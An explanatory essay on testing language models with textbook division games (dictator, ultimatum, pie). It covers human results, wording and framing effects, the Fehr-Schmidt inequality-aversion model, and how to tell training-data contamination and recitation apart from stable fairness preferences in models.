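# Contamination and framing effects when language models are tested on textbook division games

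## The division games and why a model's answer is hard to interpret

Division games are short experiments in which one or two people decide how to split a sum of money. Economists and psychologists have run them on volunteers since the 1970s to find out how much people will give up for a fair result. More recently, researchers have given the same games to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which generate text in reply to a written request (the prompt). The models very often choose an equal split, but it is unclear how well that answer predicts how the same model would divide money in a situation that no textbook describes.

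### Three games with ten dollars

In the dictator game, Player A receives $10 and decides how much to pass to Player B, who must accept the split. If A passes $3, A ends with $7 and B with $3. A purely selfish Player A passes nothing.

In the ultimatum game, A proposes a division, say $7 for A and $3 for B, and B accepts or rejects it. If B accepts, they collect those amounts; if B rejects, both get nothing. A selfish B accepts $3 because it is more than nothing, and would accept one cent for the same reason. A selfish A who foresees this offers one cent and keeps $9.99.

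In the pie game, A sorts $10 into two piles and B chooses which pile to take. If A makes piles of $7 and $3, a selfish B takes the $7 and leaves A with $3. Since A always ends up with the smaller pile, a selfish A makes that pile as large as possible by splitting the money $5 and $5. A fair A would choose the same split, so Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, used the game as a sanity check on their models. Offers clustered near half, as expected, but a model that answered "half" to every question about money would also have passed.

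The rules vary a little between studies. In the dictator game that Cook and colleagues used, B can refuse the gift, but A then keeps the whole pot, so a selfish A still offers nothing.

### What people do

People do not play like the selfish players above. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40.4% of the money and responders rejected 16.2% of the offers. The most common offer is exactly half, a finding that *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) calls extremely robust. Responders nearly always accept half and rarely accept less than a fifth. Güth and Kocher find that, given actual rejections, the offer that earns the proposer most is either half or about 40%, so even a proposer who cares only about money offers $4 or $5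 if they know how responders behave.

Gifts are smaller in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled the published experiments and found mean giving of about 28%, or $2.80 out of $10. Zhang and Ortmann re-examined this meta-analysis in 2014 and found it robust, except that letting dictators take money from the recipient as well as give it lowers giving, an effect that Engel had reported as insignificant. Individual gifts vary widely. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), in *Dictator game giving*, summarise a $10 experiment with real payment in which 79% of dictators gave something, 20% gave half, and the most common gift was $3.

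*Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, by Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, compared the dictator game with the ultimatum game to test whether fairness alone could explain proposers' offers. When real money was at stake, outcomes differed significantly between the two games, so fairness alone could not explain the offers. They also ran both games without payment. The unpaid ultimatum results did not replicate, and unpaid dictators gave differently from paid ones. Oosterbeek and colleagues excluded studies with hypothetical money from their pool.

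A game's procedure can affect behavior as much as its payoffs do. Bolton and colleagues describe the impunity game, which is closely related to the dictator game. The proposer chooses between an equal and an unequal split, and the recipient can refuse the unequal one, but refusing doesn't reduce what the proposer gets. In the last five rounds of one such experiment, every proposer took the larger share. Bolton and colleagues resolved the apparent contradiction with the dictator results by finding that dictators decide how much to give out of the money available in the whole session, and the impunity players had ten rounds each. A human average is therefore a benchmark for a model only to the extent that the people and the model were given the same task.

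### How a language model comes to play

Developers first train a model to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text, which includes economics papers, textbooks and popular accounts of the ultimatum game. They then tune the model on human feedback by having people compare or rate its replies and training it further to make the kind of reply they preferred more likely. Raters favor helpful, polite and inoffensive replies.

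In both stages, the $10 exists only as text in the prompt, and a model that "keeps" it cannot spend it. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) told their models "You have $10 to distribute between yourself and a person" and reset the context before every repetition, so no record of winnings carried over. By the standards of research on human players, all such results come from unpaid games, and experimenters cannot fix this by paying the model.

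In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) gave eight models the dictator game in ten neutral wordings. Most models' answers centred on an equal split, well above the human average of 28%. When models departed from an equal split, they tended to give away more than half, with Alibaba's Qwen the main exception. Most of the models that Cook and colleagues tested also offered close to half, but Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick usually offered almost nothing. Einwiller and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including biases from training and a reliance on fairness as the safe answer, but say these are hard to isolate.

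### Three explanations of an equal split

One possible explanation is that the model recites a published result or a textbook solution instead of responding to the payoffs in the prompt. Cook and colleagues describe such a model as "acting more like an economics student than a simulated agent". A model that copied the average human dictator would offer about $3. Five dollars is the famous answer to the *ultimatum* game, so a model that recites it in the dictator game must be borrowing from the other game or from a loose summary such as "people share fairly".

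One reply that Cook and colleagues quote looks like this borrowing. Asked to justify an offer of 40% in their dictator game, Microsoft's Phi 4 wrote that offers of 40–50% are "commonly accepted". That reason fits the ultimatum game, but in their dictator game Player A gains nothing from acceptance, since a refusal would give A the whole pot. Written reasons are weak evidence of what produced an answer, though, and researchers interpret them differently. Araujo and Uhlig, who call the copying of published responses "Parrot Mode", examined the reasons their own models gave in the ultimatum game and concluded that copying played little or no role. That seems too quick, since a model can repeat a result without mentioning its source.

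The equal split may instead be a framing effect, caused by how the game is described. Asking a model to "distribute" money "between yourself and a person" hints that both should get some. Experiments have found that descriptions affect people's choices too. Tuning on human feedback could strengthen the effect in models. Cook and colleagues suggest that a model tuned to please may pass over the better payoff for the division that looks most honest, fair or helpful. If it does so only when the prompt reads like a test of character, the prompt is causing the generosity.

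The remaining explanation is that the model has a stable fairness rule. Such a rule picks a division based on who gets what, and keeps picking the same one when the people, the goods and the setting change. The model doesn't need to have feelings about fairness to follow it. Tuning could produce either a stable rule or a habit triggered by certain words, but only a stable rule would reliably give the same answer when the game is described differently. A mixture is also possible, such as a real leaning towards equality that a familiar prompt exaggerates.

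### Why the plain game cannot separate them

Two players divide a $10 windfall. The prompt gives no information about either player, and neither gets any money if they fail to agree. If each player values every dollar equally, four well-known fairness rules give the following answers.

| Fairness rule | What it selects | Division of $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs | The same amount for each player | $5 / $5 |
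| Proportional shares | Shares that match contributions, here equal | $5 / $5 |
| Nash solution | The largest product of the two gains (5 × 5 = 25, against 6 × 4 = 24) | $5 / $5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | The same fraction, for each player, of the most that player could have got (here $10 each) | $5 / $5 |

The most common human ultimatum offer is also $5, and a word like "share" suggests the same division. Since every hypothesis predicts a $5 offer, observing one gives no reason to prefer any of them. Repeating the game doesn't help, because a hundred equal splits would show only that the reply is steady, and a recited reply would be steady too. Changing the size of the pot doesn't help either. Cook and colleagues found that their models' offers, as a share of the pot, did not depend on its size, and they count this as a sign of consistent preferences, but a model could recite "half"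 as easily for $500 as for $10.

The ambiguity affects people as well. Güth and Kocher suggest that participants split the windfall equally because they treated it as though both had contributed equally. If so, they were already following a proportional rule. When Güth and Tietz auctioned the two roles, and the proposer's role sold for twice the price of the responder's, hardly anyone proposed an equal split, and the divisions clustered around one third for the responder. The proportional rule became visible only when the players were unequal, and telling the rules in the table apart likewise requires a game in which they give different answers.

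### The Fehr-Schmidt function

Economists often describe a player's concern for equality with a formula that Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed in 1999. For two players, let *x* be a player's own payoff and *y* the other player's. The player's utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the player prefers, is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0).

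A player's utility is the money they receive, minus a penalty of α for every dollar they are behind or β for every dollar they are ahead. A selfish player has α = β = 0. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead (β ≤ α), and that β is at least 0 and less than 1. At β = 1, a player would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider very implausible.

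Now let a dictator with $10 give away *g* dollars, where *g* is at most 5. The dictator keeps 10 − g and is ahead by 10 − 2g, so

U = (10 − g) − β(10 − 2g) = 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)g.

The gift matters only through the last term. Giving away a dollar costs the dictator that dollar and shrinks the lead by two, which is worth 2β. If β is below 0.5, each dollar given is a net loss, so the best gift is zero. If β is above 0.5, each dollar given is a net gain until the lead is gone, so the best gift is $5. Giving more than $5 would cost money and put the dictator behind, so no dictator does it. If β is exactly 0.5, all gifts from zero to $5 are equally good.

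| Gift | Utility at β = 0.3 | Utility at β = 0.5 | Utility at β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| $3 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| $5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a gift of $3 is never the single best choice, yet it was the most common gift among the paid dictators of Forsythe and colleagues. About 60% of those dictators gave something between nothing and half. Fehr and Schmidt say that such data refute the prediction, and they attribute the failure to the straight-line penalty. Letting the penalty grow faster than the lead fixes this. If the penalty equals, for instance, one sixteenth of the square of the lead, the best gift out of $10 is $3.

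In the ultimatum game α matters too, because a responder rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α). A responder with α = 0.75, for example, refuses anything under $3 out of $10. A proposer with β above 0.5 offers half, and one with a lower β raises the offer only as far as the risk of rejection justifies. A proposer who doesn't mind being ahead can therefore still make a large offer, which is why studies of fairness preferences rely on the dictator game.

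Cook and colleagues fitted a version of this function with a term for random variation to their models' dictator answers. (They swap the two Greek letters, so their α is the penalty for being ahead.) For every model they could fit except Llama 4 Maverick, they report a stronger aversion to inequality than experiments on people usually find. That comparison calls for caution because the fitted penalties for being ahead, once converted from logarithms, exceed 1 for all those models. A penalty above 1 would mean a readiness to destroy one's own money to shrink a lead, which a dictator game does not test. The equations also have three unknowns (two penalties and the amount of noise), but dictator answers show only how steeply the frequency of choices falls on either side of half, so different sets of penalties fit the same answers equally well.

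Even a perfect fit would not show why a model chose as it did. The function describes only the choices, so a model that recites "half" gets a high β, as does a model that follows a fairness rule. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that background knowledge may be mixed into their models' responses and do not try to separate it from preference. The function also assumes that equality is the reference point. Fehr and Schmidt defend this assumption for the laboratory, where strangers enter as equals and chance assigns the roles, but treat the right reference point in other settings as an empirical question.

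### Why a wrong measurement matters

Outside the laboratory, the two sides in a negotiation often have different reference points. Fehr and Schmidt cite evidence that wages in other school districts strongly affect bargaining between teachers' unions and school boards. If the union and the board look to different districts, they will disagree about what wage is fair.

Suppose two software agents bargain over a $10 gain from a project to which the first agent's owner contributed 70% of the cost and the second's 30%. The first agent divides in proportion to contribution and demands $7. The second divides equally and demands $5. Their demands total $12, so there is no deal unless one gives way. If the agents swap rules, they demand $5 and $3, leaving $2 unclaimed. In the plain dictator game both agents would have answered $5, and a tester who concluded that they shared a rule would have predicted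 an easy agreement.

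## How wording changes the way people divide money

An owner who paid 70% of a project's cost can cite that payment as a reason for a larger share, however it is worded. People who divide money in experiments also respond to much smaller differences. The share of generous players has moved by tens of percentage points when experimenters let players earn their roles in a quiz, added an option that most players ignore, or replaced one verb with another. A new verb changes only the description, but a quiz or an extra option also changes the situation, so players may have better reasons than the wording for responding to it.

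### Earned roles and earned money

In the early 1980s Hoffman and Spitzer had pairs of people bargain face to face over $14. One person in each pair, the controller, could end the talks and leave with $12. When controllers were chosen at random, all 12 pairs split the money evenly, so every controller accepted $7 instead of the $12 they could have taken. When controllers won the position in a contest and the instructions described it as earned, only 4 of 22 pairs split evenly, and the controllers took $12.52 on average.

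Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991; journal version 1994) applied the idea to the ultimatum game in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*. They suspected that the standard instructions encourage sharing. These instructions describe the $10 as "provisionally allocated" to the pair, which leaves open whose money it is. The experimenter then assigns the roles at random, as officials do with hunting permits when they want to be fair. Players who are treated fairly by the experimenter may feel that they should treat each other fairly too.

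Hoffman and colleagues varied how proposers were chosen and how the game was described. In some sessions, 12 participants answered ten questions on current events, and the six with the best scores became proposers, a right the instructions said they had earned. In some sessions, the proposer became a seller who named a price, and the responder became a buyer who could buy or refuse. This changed the story but not the payoffs, because each price stood for one division of the $10. At a price of $8, the seller received $8 and the buyer $2.

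More than 85% of proposers offered $4 or more when chance decided the roles and the game had its usual wording, compared with fewer than 45% when participants earned their roles in a quiz and the wording presented the game as a sale. The sale wording lowered offers on its own (p = 0.03, meaning that if the wording had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time), and so did the quiz (p = 0.04). Once one change was in place, adding the other made no statistically significant difference.

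A seller may ask for more simply because buyers expect to pay, so Hoffman and colleagues also ran dictator versions in which the buyer had to accept any price. Earned roles lowered gifts in these versions too (p = 0.01). Only 4% of the dictators who had earned their role gave $4, and none gave $5. But the quiz is a real event in the players' shared history, like a contribution to a project, so it is debatable whether a response to it counts as a framing effect. Hoffman and colleagues also suggest that players who read that they have "earned the right" to an advantage may take this as a hint that the experimenter wants them to use it.

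To remove the experimenter's influence, the researchers hid the dictators' choices from everyone. Each dictator carried an envelope to the back of the room and opened it inside a large cardboard box. Most envelopes held ten $1 bills and ten blank slips. The dictator kept any ten and sealed the other ten inside, so all the returned envelopes felt equally thick. Two of every 14 envelopes held only slips, so a recipient who found no money could not conclude that someone had been mean. Of the 36 dictators who had money to divide, two thirds left none and two left $5. The instructions for this version did not mention a sale or an earned right.

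About 40% of dictators still shared in later experiments of this kind, according to Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002), *Hardnose the Dictator*. Cherry and colleagues therefore combined anonymity with earned money. When the stakes were also high, 97% of dictators kept everything, which Buchanan (2017), in *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera*, calls astounding. In the Fehr-Schmidt function, nearly all of those dictators have a β below 0.5. Many of them would probably have appeared to have a higher β if the money had been a windfall and an experimenter had been watching.

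### Adding the option to take

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, recruited undergraduates at the University of Maryland and gave every player $5. Each dictator received another $5 to keep or pass on in steps of 50 cents. Some dictators could also take money from the recipient.

| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
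| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5, or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, after both players had earned their money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

These results are hard to reconcile with any theory in which people rank divisions by their payoffs alone. If a dictator has a fixed ranking and chooses the best division available, a new option may lead them to choose that option, but it cannot make them switch from giving a dollar to giving nothing, since both choices were already available. In List's experiment, the share of givers fell by 36 percentage points when taking $1 became possible. Only about 20% of dictators took the dollar, according to *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022). Even if all of these takers would otherwise have given, the remaining 16 points or so must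 come from people who would have given in the first version but neither gave nor took in the second.

List's baseline group was small, but others have found the same pattern. *Dictator Game Giving: Altruism or Artefact?* (Bardsley, 2008) reports an experiment, run before List's, in which letting people take a partner's money reversed their generosity. Cappelen and colleagues later found that the share of givers fell from 74% to 34%.

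In the row for earned money, both players had spent half an hour sorting mail for a charity. Dictators earned $10 for this and recipients $5. Two thirds of the dictators then neither gave nor took. As in the quiz experiments, earning makes people less willing to give their own money away, but apparently it also makes them less willing to take somebody else's, so it doesn't simply make them selfish.

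In *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, Abraham and Krčál (2026) tested whether a more lifelike game would give steadier results. Each of 144 dictators at a Czech university had €15 and was paired with a recipient who had €5. When chance decided whether a pair would play, adding the option to take money from the recipient lowered the share of dictators who gave from 64% to 42% (p = 0.057). When recipients decided whether to enter, as people decide whether to ask for help, the share fell only from 50% to 43%. This is weak evidence of greater stability, because the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant, and the second drop was smaller partly because fewer dictators gave to begin with.

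### Changing only the words

*The power of moral words* (Capraro and Vanzo, 2019) isolates the effect of wording in a dictator game with two outcomes. Either the dictator gets 50 cents and the other participant gets nothing, or the reverse. Having only two options let Capraro and Vanzo change a single word and leave the rest of the instructions as they were. One group chose between "steal" and "don't steal", while five other groups saw "take", "demand", "give", "donate" or "boost" instead. The screen showed the payoffs beside each option, and the study excluded anyone who could not say which choice earned more.

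The remaining 567 people, all recruited online, amounted to about 95 per verb. Overall, 14.1% of them let the other person have the money. The figure was 5.0% when the generous act was to "boost" the other participant and 29.5% when the selfish act was to "steal". People were more generous with "steal" than with any of the other five verbs, and significantly less generous with "boost" than with "take" or "demand". The other differences, including the one between "give" and "take", could be due to chance.

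That last result agrees with other experiments that found no effect. Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues ran three dictator experiments for their 2013 paper *Do people care about social context?* According to the list of conditions in Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues (2024), *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence*, they compared giving with taking, and the words "give" and "keep" with the neutral "transfer". Behavior did not depend on the description. Four other teams also failed to find more generosity in a taking version than in a giving version, but Swope and colleagues and Krupka and Weber did find it. Most of these comparisons change more than the wording. Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales (2021) point out in *Playing with words* that the taking version usually gives the money to the recipient at the start, or splits it between the players, whereas the giving version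 gives it to the dictator.

The choice of words may explain why some studies find a framing effect and others do not. "Give", "take", "keep" and "transfer" are everyday words with little moral weight, and people treat them as near-synonyms for moving money. "Steal" implies that the act is wrong and that the money belongs to someone else. Capraro and Vanzo told participants only that 50 cents were "available", so a participant who read "steal" may reasonably have inferred that the money already belonged to the other participant. Other explanations remain possible, since the study also used an all-or-nothing choice and very small stakes.

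Wording can also lead people to favor one idea of fairness over another. In the trade-off game, one person chooses between two ways to divide money among three people, one equal and one with a larger total. Capraro and Rand found in 2018 that players chose the equal division more often when the options were labeled "more fair" and "less fair", and the larger total more often when they were labeled "more generous" and "less generous". A tester who saw only one of these versions could easily conclude that the players had a settled preference for equality or for larger totals.

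Describing money as a tax can change how much people give. In *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005) had each participant play a dictator game with a charity of their choice. The participant and the charity started with either $18 and $2 or $15 and $5, respectively. Someone who cares only about the final amounts would give $3 less in the second case. When the instructions only stated the starting amounts, people barely reduced their gifts. When the instructions explained that the charity's money was a tax on the participant's own $20, people reduced their gifts by almost the full $3. Chang, Chen and Krupka found that the effect of politically loaded wording also depended on the dictators' political views.

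Labels for the other player also affect behavior, at least in some games. Burnham, McCabe and Smith reported in 2000 that people behaved differently when the other player was called a "partner" rather than an "opponent" in a trust game, in which a first player can pass money to a second, the money grows on the way, and the second player decides how much to return. A first player who reads "opponent" may keep the money because they expect to get nothing back, even if they care just as much about the other person. Expectations seem to matter in a similar way in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by defecting although both do better if both cooperate. People cooperate more when experimenters call it the "Community Game" than when they call it the "Wall Street Game", but Ellingsen and colleagues found that such effects vanished when the players moved one after the other,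 so that the second player knew what the first had done. A dictator doesn't have to guess what the recipient will do either, so the result for "partner" and "opponent" is poor evidence about how dictators would respond to the same labels.

### One set of numbers, two stories

In all these games, the person dividing the money can also gain from it, so people may divide it differently because they allow themselves to be more or less selfish. In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) avoided this problem by asking people to divide goods between two strangers.

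Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked respondents which of five ways to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith was the most just. Jones's body extracts 100 milligrams of an imaginary vitamin F from each grapefruit and none from an avocado. Smith's body extracts 50 milligrams from either fruit. Both men want the fruit only for the vitamin, and they cannot trade afterwards.

They then told a second group a story about taste. Jones likes grapefruit and will pay up to $1.00 a pound for it, but detests avocados. Smith likes both fruits equally and will pay up to $0.50 a pound for either. The two men are in the same tax bracket. The numbers are the same as before, with cents of willingness to pay in place of milligrams of vitamin.

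| Jones's fruit | Smith's fruit | Value to Jones / Smith | Needs story (163 people) | Taste story (122 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600 / 600 | 8% | 9% |
| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 600 / 900 | 0% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 800 / 800 | 82% | 28% |
| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 900 / 750 | 8% | 24% |
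| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 1,200 / 600 | 2% | 35% |

When the story was about health, a large majority gave both men the same amount of vitamin. When it was about enjoyment, the most popular answer gave Jones all the grapefruit, which produces the largest total and leaves Smith with half as much value as Jones. The fairness rules that agreed on $5 in the plain dictator game do not all agree here. If both men get nothing without an agreement, the Nash solution selects the bottom row, because 1,200 × 600 is the largest product available. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution selects the row with eight grapefruit for Jones, since each man then gets two thirds of his maximum of 1,200. Equalizing payoffs also gives that row, provided that no avocados are wasted on Jones.

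To separate these last two rules, Yaari and Bar-Hillel lowered the vitamin Smith gets from each fruit to 20 milligrams. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule still gives Jones eight grapefruit, while equal vitamin now requires four for Jones and eight for Smith. Of 146 people, 82% compensated Smith for his weaker digestion by choosing the equal-vitamin division, and 7% chose the Kalai-Smorodinsky division. In the taste story with the corresponding change, only 6% of 102 people compensated him for his weaker appetite by equalizing the two values, and 47% gave Jones all the grapefruit.

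Even in the needs story, only 38% of 52 people chose equal intake when Smith's body extracted just 9.1 milligrams per fruit. Equal intake then required giving Jones two grapefruit and Smith everything else. Another 27% gave each man six grapefruit and Smith the avocados. People seem to feel that Jones should not have to give up more and more of his share because of Smith's metabolism.

The two problems arguably match only in their numbers. A milligram of vitamin is the same for Jones as for Smith, whereas a willingness to pay 50 cents is a poor measure of how much a person enjoys a fruit. On this view, the respondents were answering different questions, so their answers were bound to differ. Yaari and Bar-Hillel similarly conclude that the fruit and the two value functions do not provide enough information to determine a just division. They add that most real cases mix needs with tastes,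 and Bar-Hillel (1992), in *Judgments of Distributive Justice*, points out that real problems do not come labelled as one or the other. A story therefore provides some of the information a fairness rule needs by indicating what the numbers measure.

### Norms or artefacts

Most economists and psychologists who accept these effects explain them in one of two ways. The first explanation is that wording changes which social norm people think applies. In their 2013 study of giving and taking, Krupka and Weber paid participants to match one another's ratings of how appropriate each choice was, and these ratings accounted for the difference in sharing between the two versions. Capraro and Vanzo, who tested six verbs, asked 221 new people how right or wrong each act was. The difference between the two options' ratings under a given verb predicted how many people in the original experiment had been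 generous.

List's result has a similar natural explanation. Once taking is possible, giving nothing is no longer the most selfish choice, so a dictator can give nothing and still feel decent. Abraham and Krčál asked their dictators what they thought recipients expected. In the version where chance decided who played, the average answer fell from a gift of about €1 to a loss of about 70 cents when taking became possible.

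The Fehr-Schmidt function and its relatives assign the same value to two descriptions of the same division, so they can't account for such findings. Capraro, Halpern and Perc therefore propose functions that take the description into account, and call the result language-based preferences. These functions can fit the data, but a function that can assign any value to any wording would fit any result. It can't predict choices unless something independent of them, such as the moral ratings, fixes the values in advance.

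The rival explanation is that the effects are artefacts of the laboratory. Participants know that a researcher is watching and use clues in the instructions to work out what the researcher wants. Bardsley judged that his data favored this explanation, although he also urged economists to take context-specific norms seriously. List points out that an authority figure hands the dictator money and then asks whether the dictator would like to share it, which comes close to a request. The cardboard-box experiment also supports this explanation, because most of the giving disappeared when the researchers could no longer see it.

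Moral ratings can't show whether participants sincerely think stealing is wrong or only think the researcher disapproves of it, because they would avoid the option called "steal" in either case. Secrecy doesn't settle the question either, since people also follow many real norms less closely when nobody is watching. The balance seems to differ between experiments. Hints from the researcher are a plausible cause where giving depends on being seen, but a much less plausible one in Yaari and Bar-Hillel's grapefruit problem. Their respondents had no money at stake and no selfishness to hide, and groups of professional economists answered the needs question almost the same way as everyone else.

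Ordinary people also seem to know that wording has this effect. Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales let recipients choose which of the six descriptions the dictator would read. The 332 recipients in their first study picked "steal" more often than the one time in six expected by chance. In a follow-up, those who picked "steal" were more likely to expect to get the money than those who picked "boost".

### Sensitivity to a story and knowledge of the results

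People can have good reason to divide things differently when the story changes. Someone who gives Smith extra fruit when he is malnourished, but not when he is merely unenthusiastic, has understood both stories and is applying a view many people would defend. A change looks more like an error if the person would disown it after comparing the two versions, as might happen with "give" and "transfer". The same standard is reasonable for language models. A model that ignored the difference between needs and tastes would be more consistent than Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents, but arguably worse at judging what is fair.

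A model, however, may have been trained on reports of these experiments. Researchers have since tested models with similar verbs and ownership cues. If a model becomes more generous when the selfish option is called "steal", it could be responding to the word as people do, or it could be reproducing the results Capraro and Vanzo published.

The doubt extends to studies that use models as measuring instruments. Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues collected 61 sets of dictator-game instructions from 12 papers and asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, how positively 1,000 people would rate keeping all the money, giving half and giving everything under each set, on a scale from 1 to 7. Human participants had been more generous where GPT-4 rated the generous options further above the selfish one (a slope of 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.13). For the six verbs, GPT-4 rated keeping the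 money at 1.50 under "steal" and 3.25 under "boost", which matches the order of the human results. But the paper with those results, including its instructions, had been public since 2019, and GPT-4 came out four years later, in 2023.

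## What models know about the published experiments

A publication date can't show whether GPT-4 based its ratings of "steal" and "boost" on memorized results from Capraro and Vanzo or on the words' general meanings. Showing that a model is repeating a known result requires separate evidence for each of three claims.

Contamination means the published result, or something close to it, is in the training data. This is likely whenever a paper came out before the developer collected the data. Recognition means the model identifies the game in the prompt, which a researcher can test by asking it. Recitation means the model gives the published answer instead of responding to the payoffs. To show recitation, a researcher has to change something, such as the payoffs or the information available to the model, and see whether the answer changes.

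None of these claims implies the next. A model may have a paper in its training data but fail to connect it with the prompt, or it may correctly name the ultimatum game but still choose based on the payoffs. A model could also recite without recognizing anything, if thousands of articles praising equal splits had left it with a habit of answering "half".

### Testing memory and recognition

Researchers can look for contamination by asking a model to write out an experiment's instructions. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) did this in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* with two games that test how many steps ahead a player thinks. In the beauty contest, everyone names a number, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, usually two thirds. In the 11–20 money request game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they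 ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should therefore ask for 19, one who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on.

Gao and colleagues sent each request to each model 100 times. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, gave correct instructions for the beauty contest in 75% to 100% of attempts. For the 11–20 game, only Claude 3 Sonnet succeeded, in 2.9% of attempts.

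If a model can state a game's detailed rules when given only its name, that is good evidence of contamination, because nobody could guess them. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen the game. Arad and Rubinstein published the 11–20 game in a leading economics journal in 2012, so developers probably had the paper, or some discussion of it, in their training data. But models tend to reproduce word for word only text that appeared many times in their training data, and a model could retain the fact that most people ask for 17 without retaining the instructions. Searching the training data for copies also has limits, even for people with access to it. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) points out that paraphrased and translated test items get past the usual filters, and cites audits that found leakage of 1% to 45% in popular question-answering tests.

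Recognition is easier to establish, and for the plain division games it hardly needs testing. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a collection of behavioral-science tasks, uses prompts that describe the model as "playing an economics game" and label the two sides of the ultimatum game the Proposer and the Responder, as the textbooks do.

A model that can name a game when asked may not have recognized it while playing, since the question prompts it to look for a match. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested recognition separately from play in 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). Recognizing a game did not predict how a model played it. A weak relationship could easily have gone unnoticed with only 12 models, but the result is a reason not to treat recognition as proof that a model is reciting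 what it has read.

### Predicting the results of 108 experiments

A model might also recall an experiment's numerical results without being able to reproduce its instructions. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, collected the instructions of 108 dictator-game experiments from 38 articles and 12 countries. They pasted each set into GPT-4 and asked it to imagine 1,000 people in the relevant country facing the decision and estimate how many would make each choice. The instructions were the original ones or the researchers' own translations, so GPT-4 could have matched them with a paper in its training data.

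In the 94 standard dictator games, people had given 30.6% of the money on average. GPT-4 predicted 42.4% and overestimated giving in 74 of the 94. For 41 experiments, Capraro and colleagues could also compare the predicted choices with the real ones.

| What the dictator did | People | GPT-4's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Kept everything | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Gave half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Gave everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

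GPT-4 predicted the general shape of the distribution correctly, with peaks at nothing, half and everything, but it predicted that far too many people would give everything away. It also predicted too few people giving half, partly because it often answered in ranges, such as 250 people giving between €5 and €9 out of €16, and Capraro and colleagues spread those people evenly over the range.

These errors are evidence against the idea that GPT-4 was looking up each experiment. If it had been, its predictions should have been best for famous papers and for those published before 2021, when its training data ended. Neither the number of citations nor the publication date had a statistically significant effect on the error. GPT-4 also predicted one experiment published after 2021 more accurately than one published before. In a Spanish experiment that Brañas-Garza published in 2007, dictators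 gave 12% and GPT-4 predicted 52.5%. In an American experiment that Antinyan and colleagues published in 2024, dictators gave 33.3% and GPT-4 predicted 36%.

GPT-4 could still have relied on a general impression of the literature. Its answers sometimes referred to research in behavioral economics, and it correctly predicted that fewer people give when they can also take, as several published experiments had found. A good understanding of people might have led to the same prediction. The test also covered GPT-4's predictions about others, not its own choices, and predicting what people give would not obviously lead a model to give the same amount.

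These figures describe older models. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is a newer and broader test, built from 20 datasets, that includes economic choices among many other tasks. Models that scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam of knowledge and reasoning, were also better at predicting how groups of people respond (a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be perfect). Newer models therefore probably predict people's responses better than GPT-4 did. But a model that does well on such an exam both reasons better and remembers more, so the correlation can't show which of the two improves its predictions.

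### The reasons models give

Researchers can also ask a model why it chose a division. When Cook and colleagues did so in their dictator game, the replies tended to mention fairness and research on the *ultimatum* game. If A offers B $4 out of $10 in an ultimatum game, B can refuse and leave both with nothing, whereas in a dictator game B has no power to refuse.

| Game | If B accepts | If B refuses |
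|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | A gets $6, B gets $4 | Both get nothing |
| Dictator game in Cook and colleagues | A gets $6, B gets $4 | A gets $10, B gets nothing |

Phi 4's output described its 40% offer as both "commonly accepted" and "maximizing my share". The second description would make sense in the ultimatum game, where a proposer who offers less risks losing everything. But in the game Phi 4 was playing, A earns $4 more if B refuses, so A maximizes its share by offering nothing.

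The prompt made this mistake easy. It describes an offer that the other player can accept or reject, as in the ultimatum game, and changes only what happens after a rejection. Cook and colleagues had unintentionally built a near-miss variant of the ultimatum game, meaning a version that looks like the textbook game but has a changed rule, so the textbook answer no longer applies.

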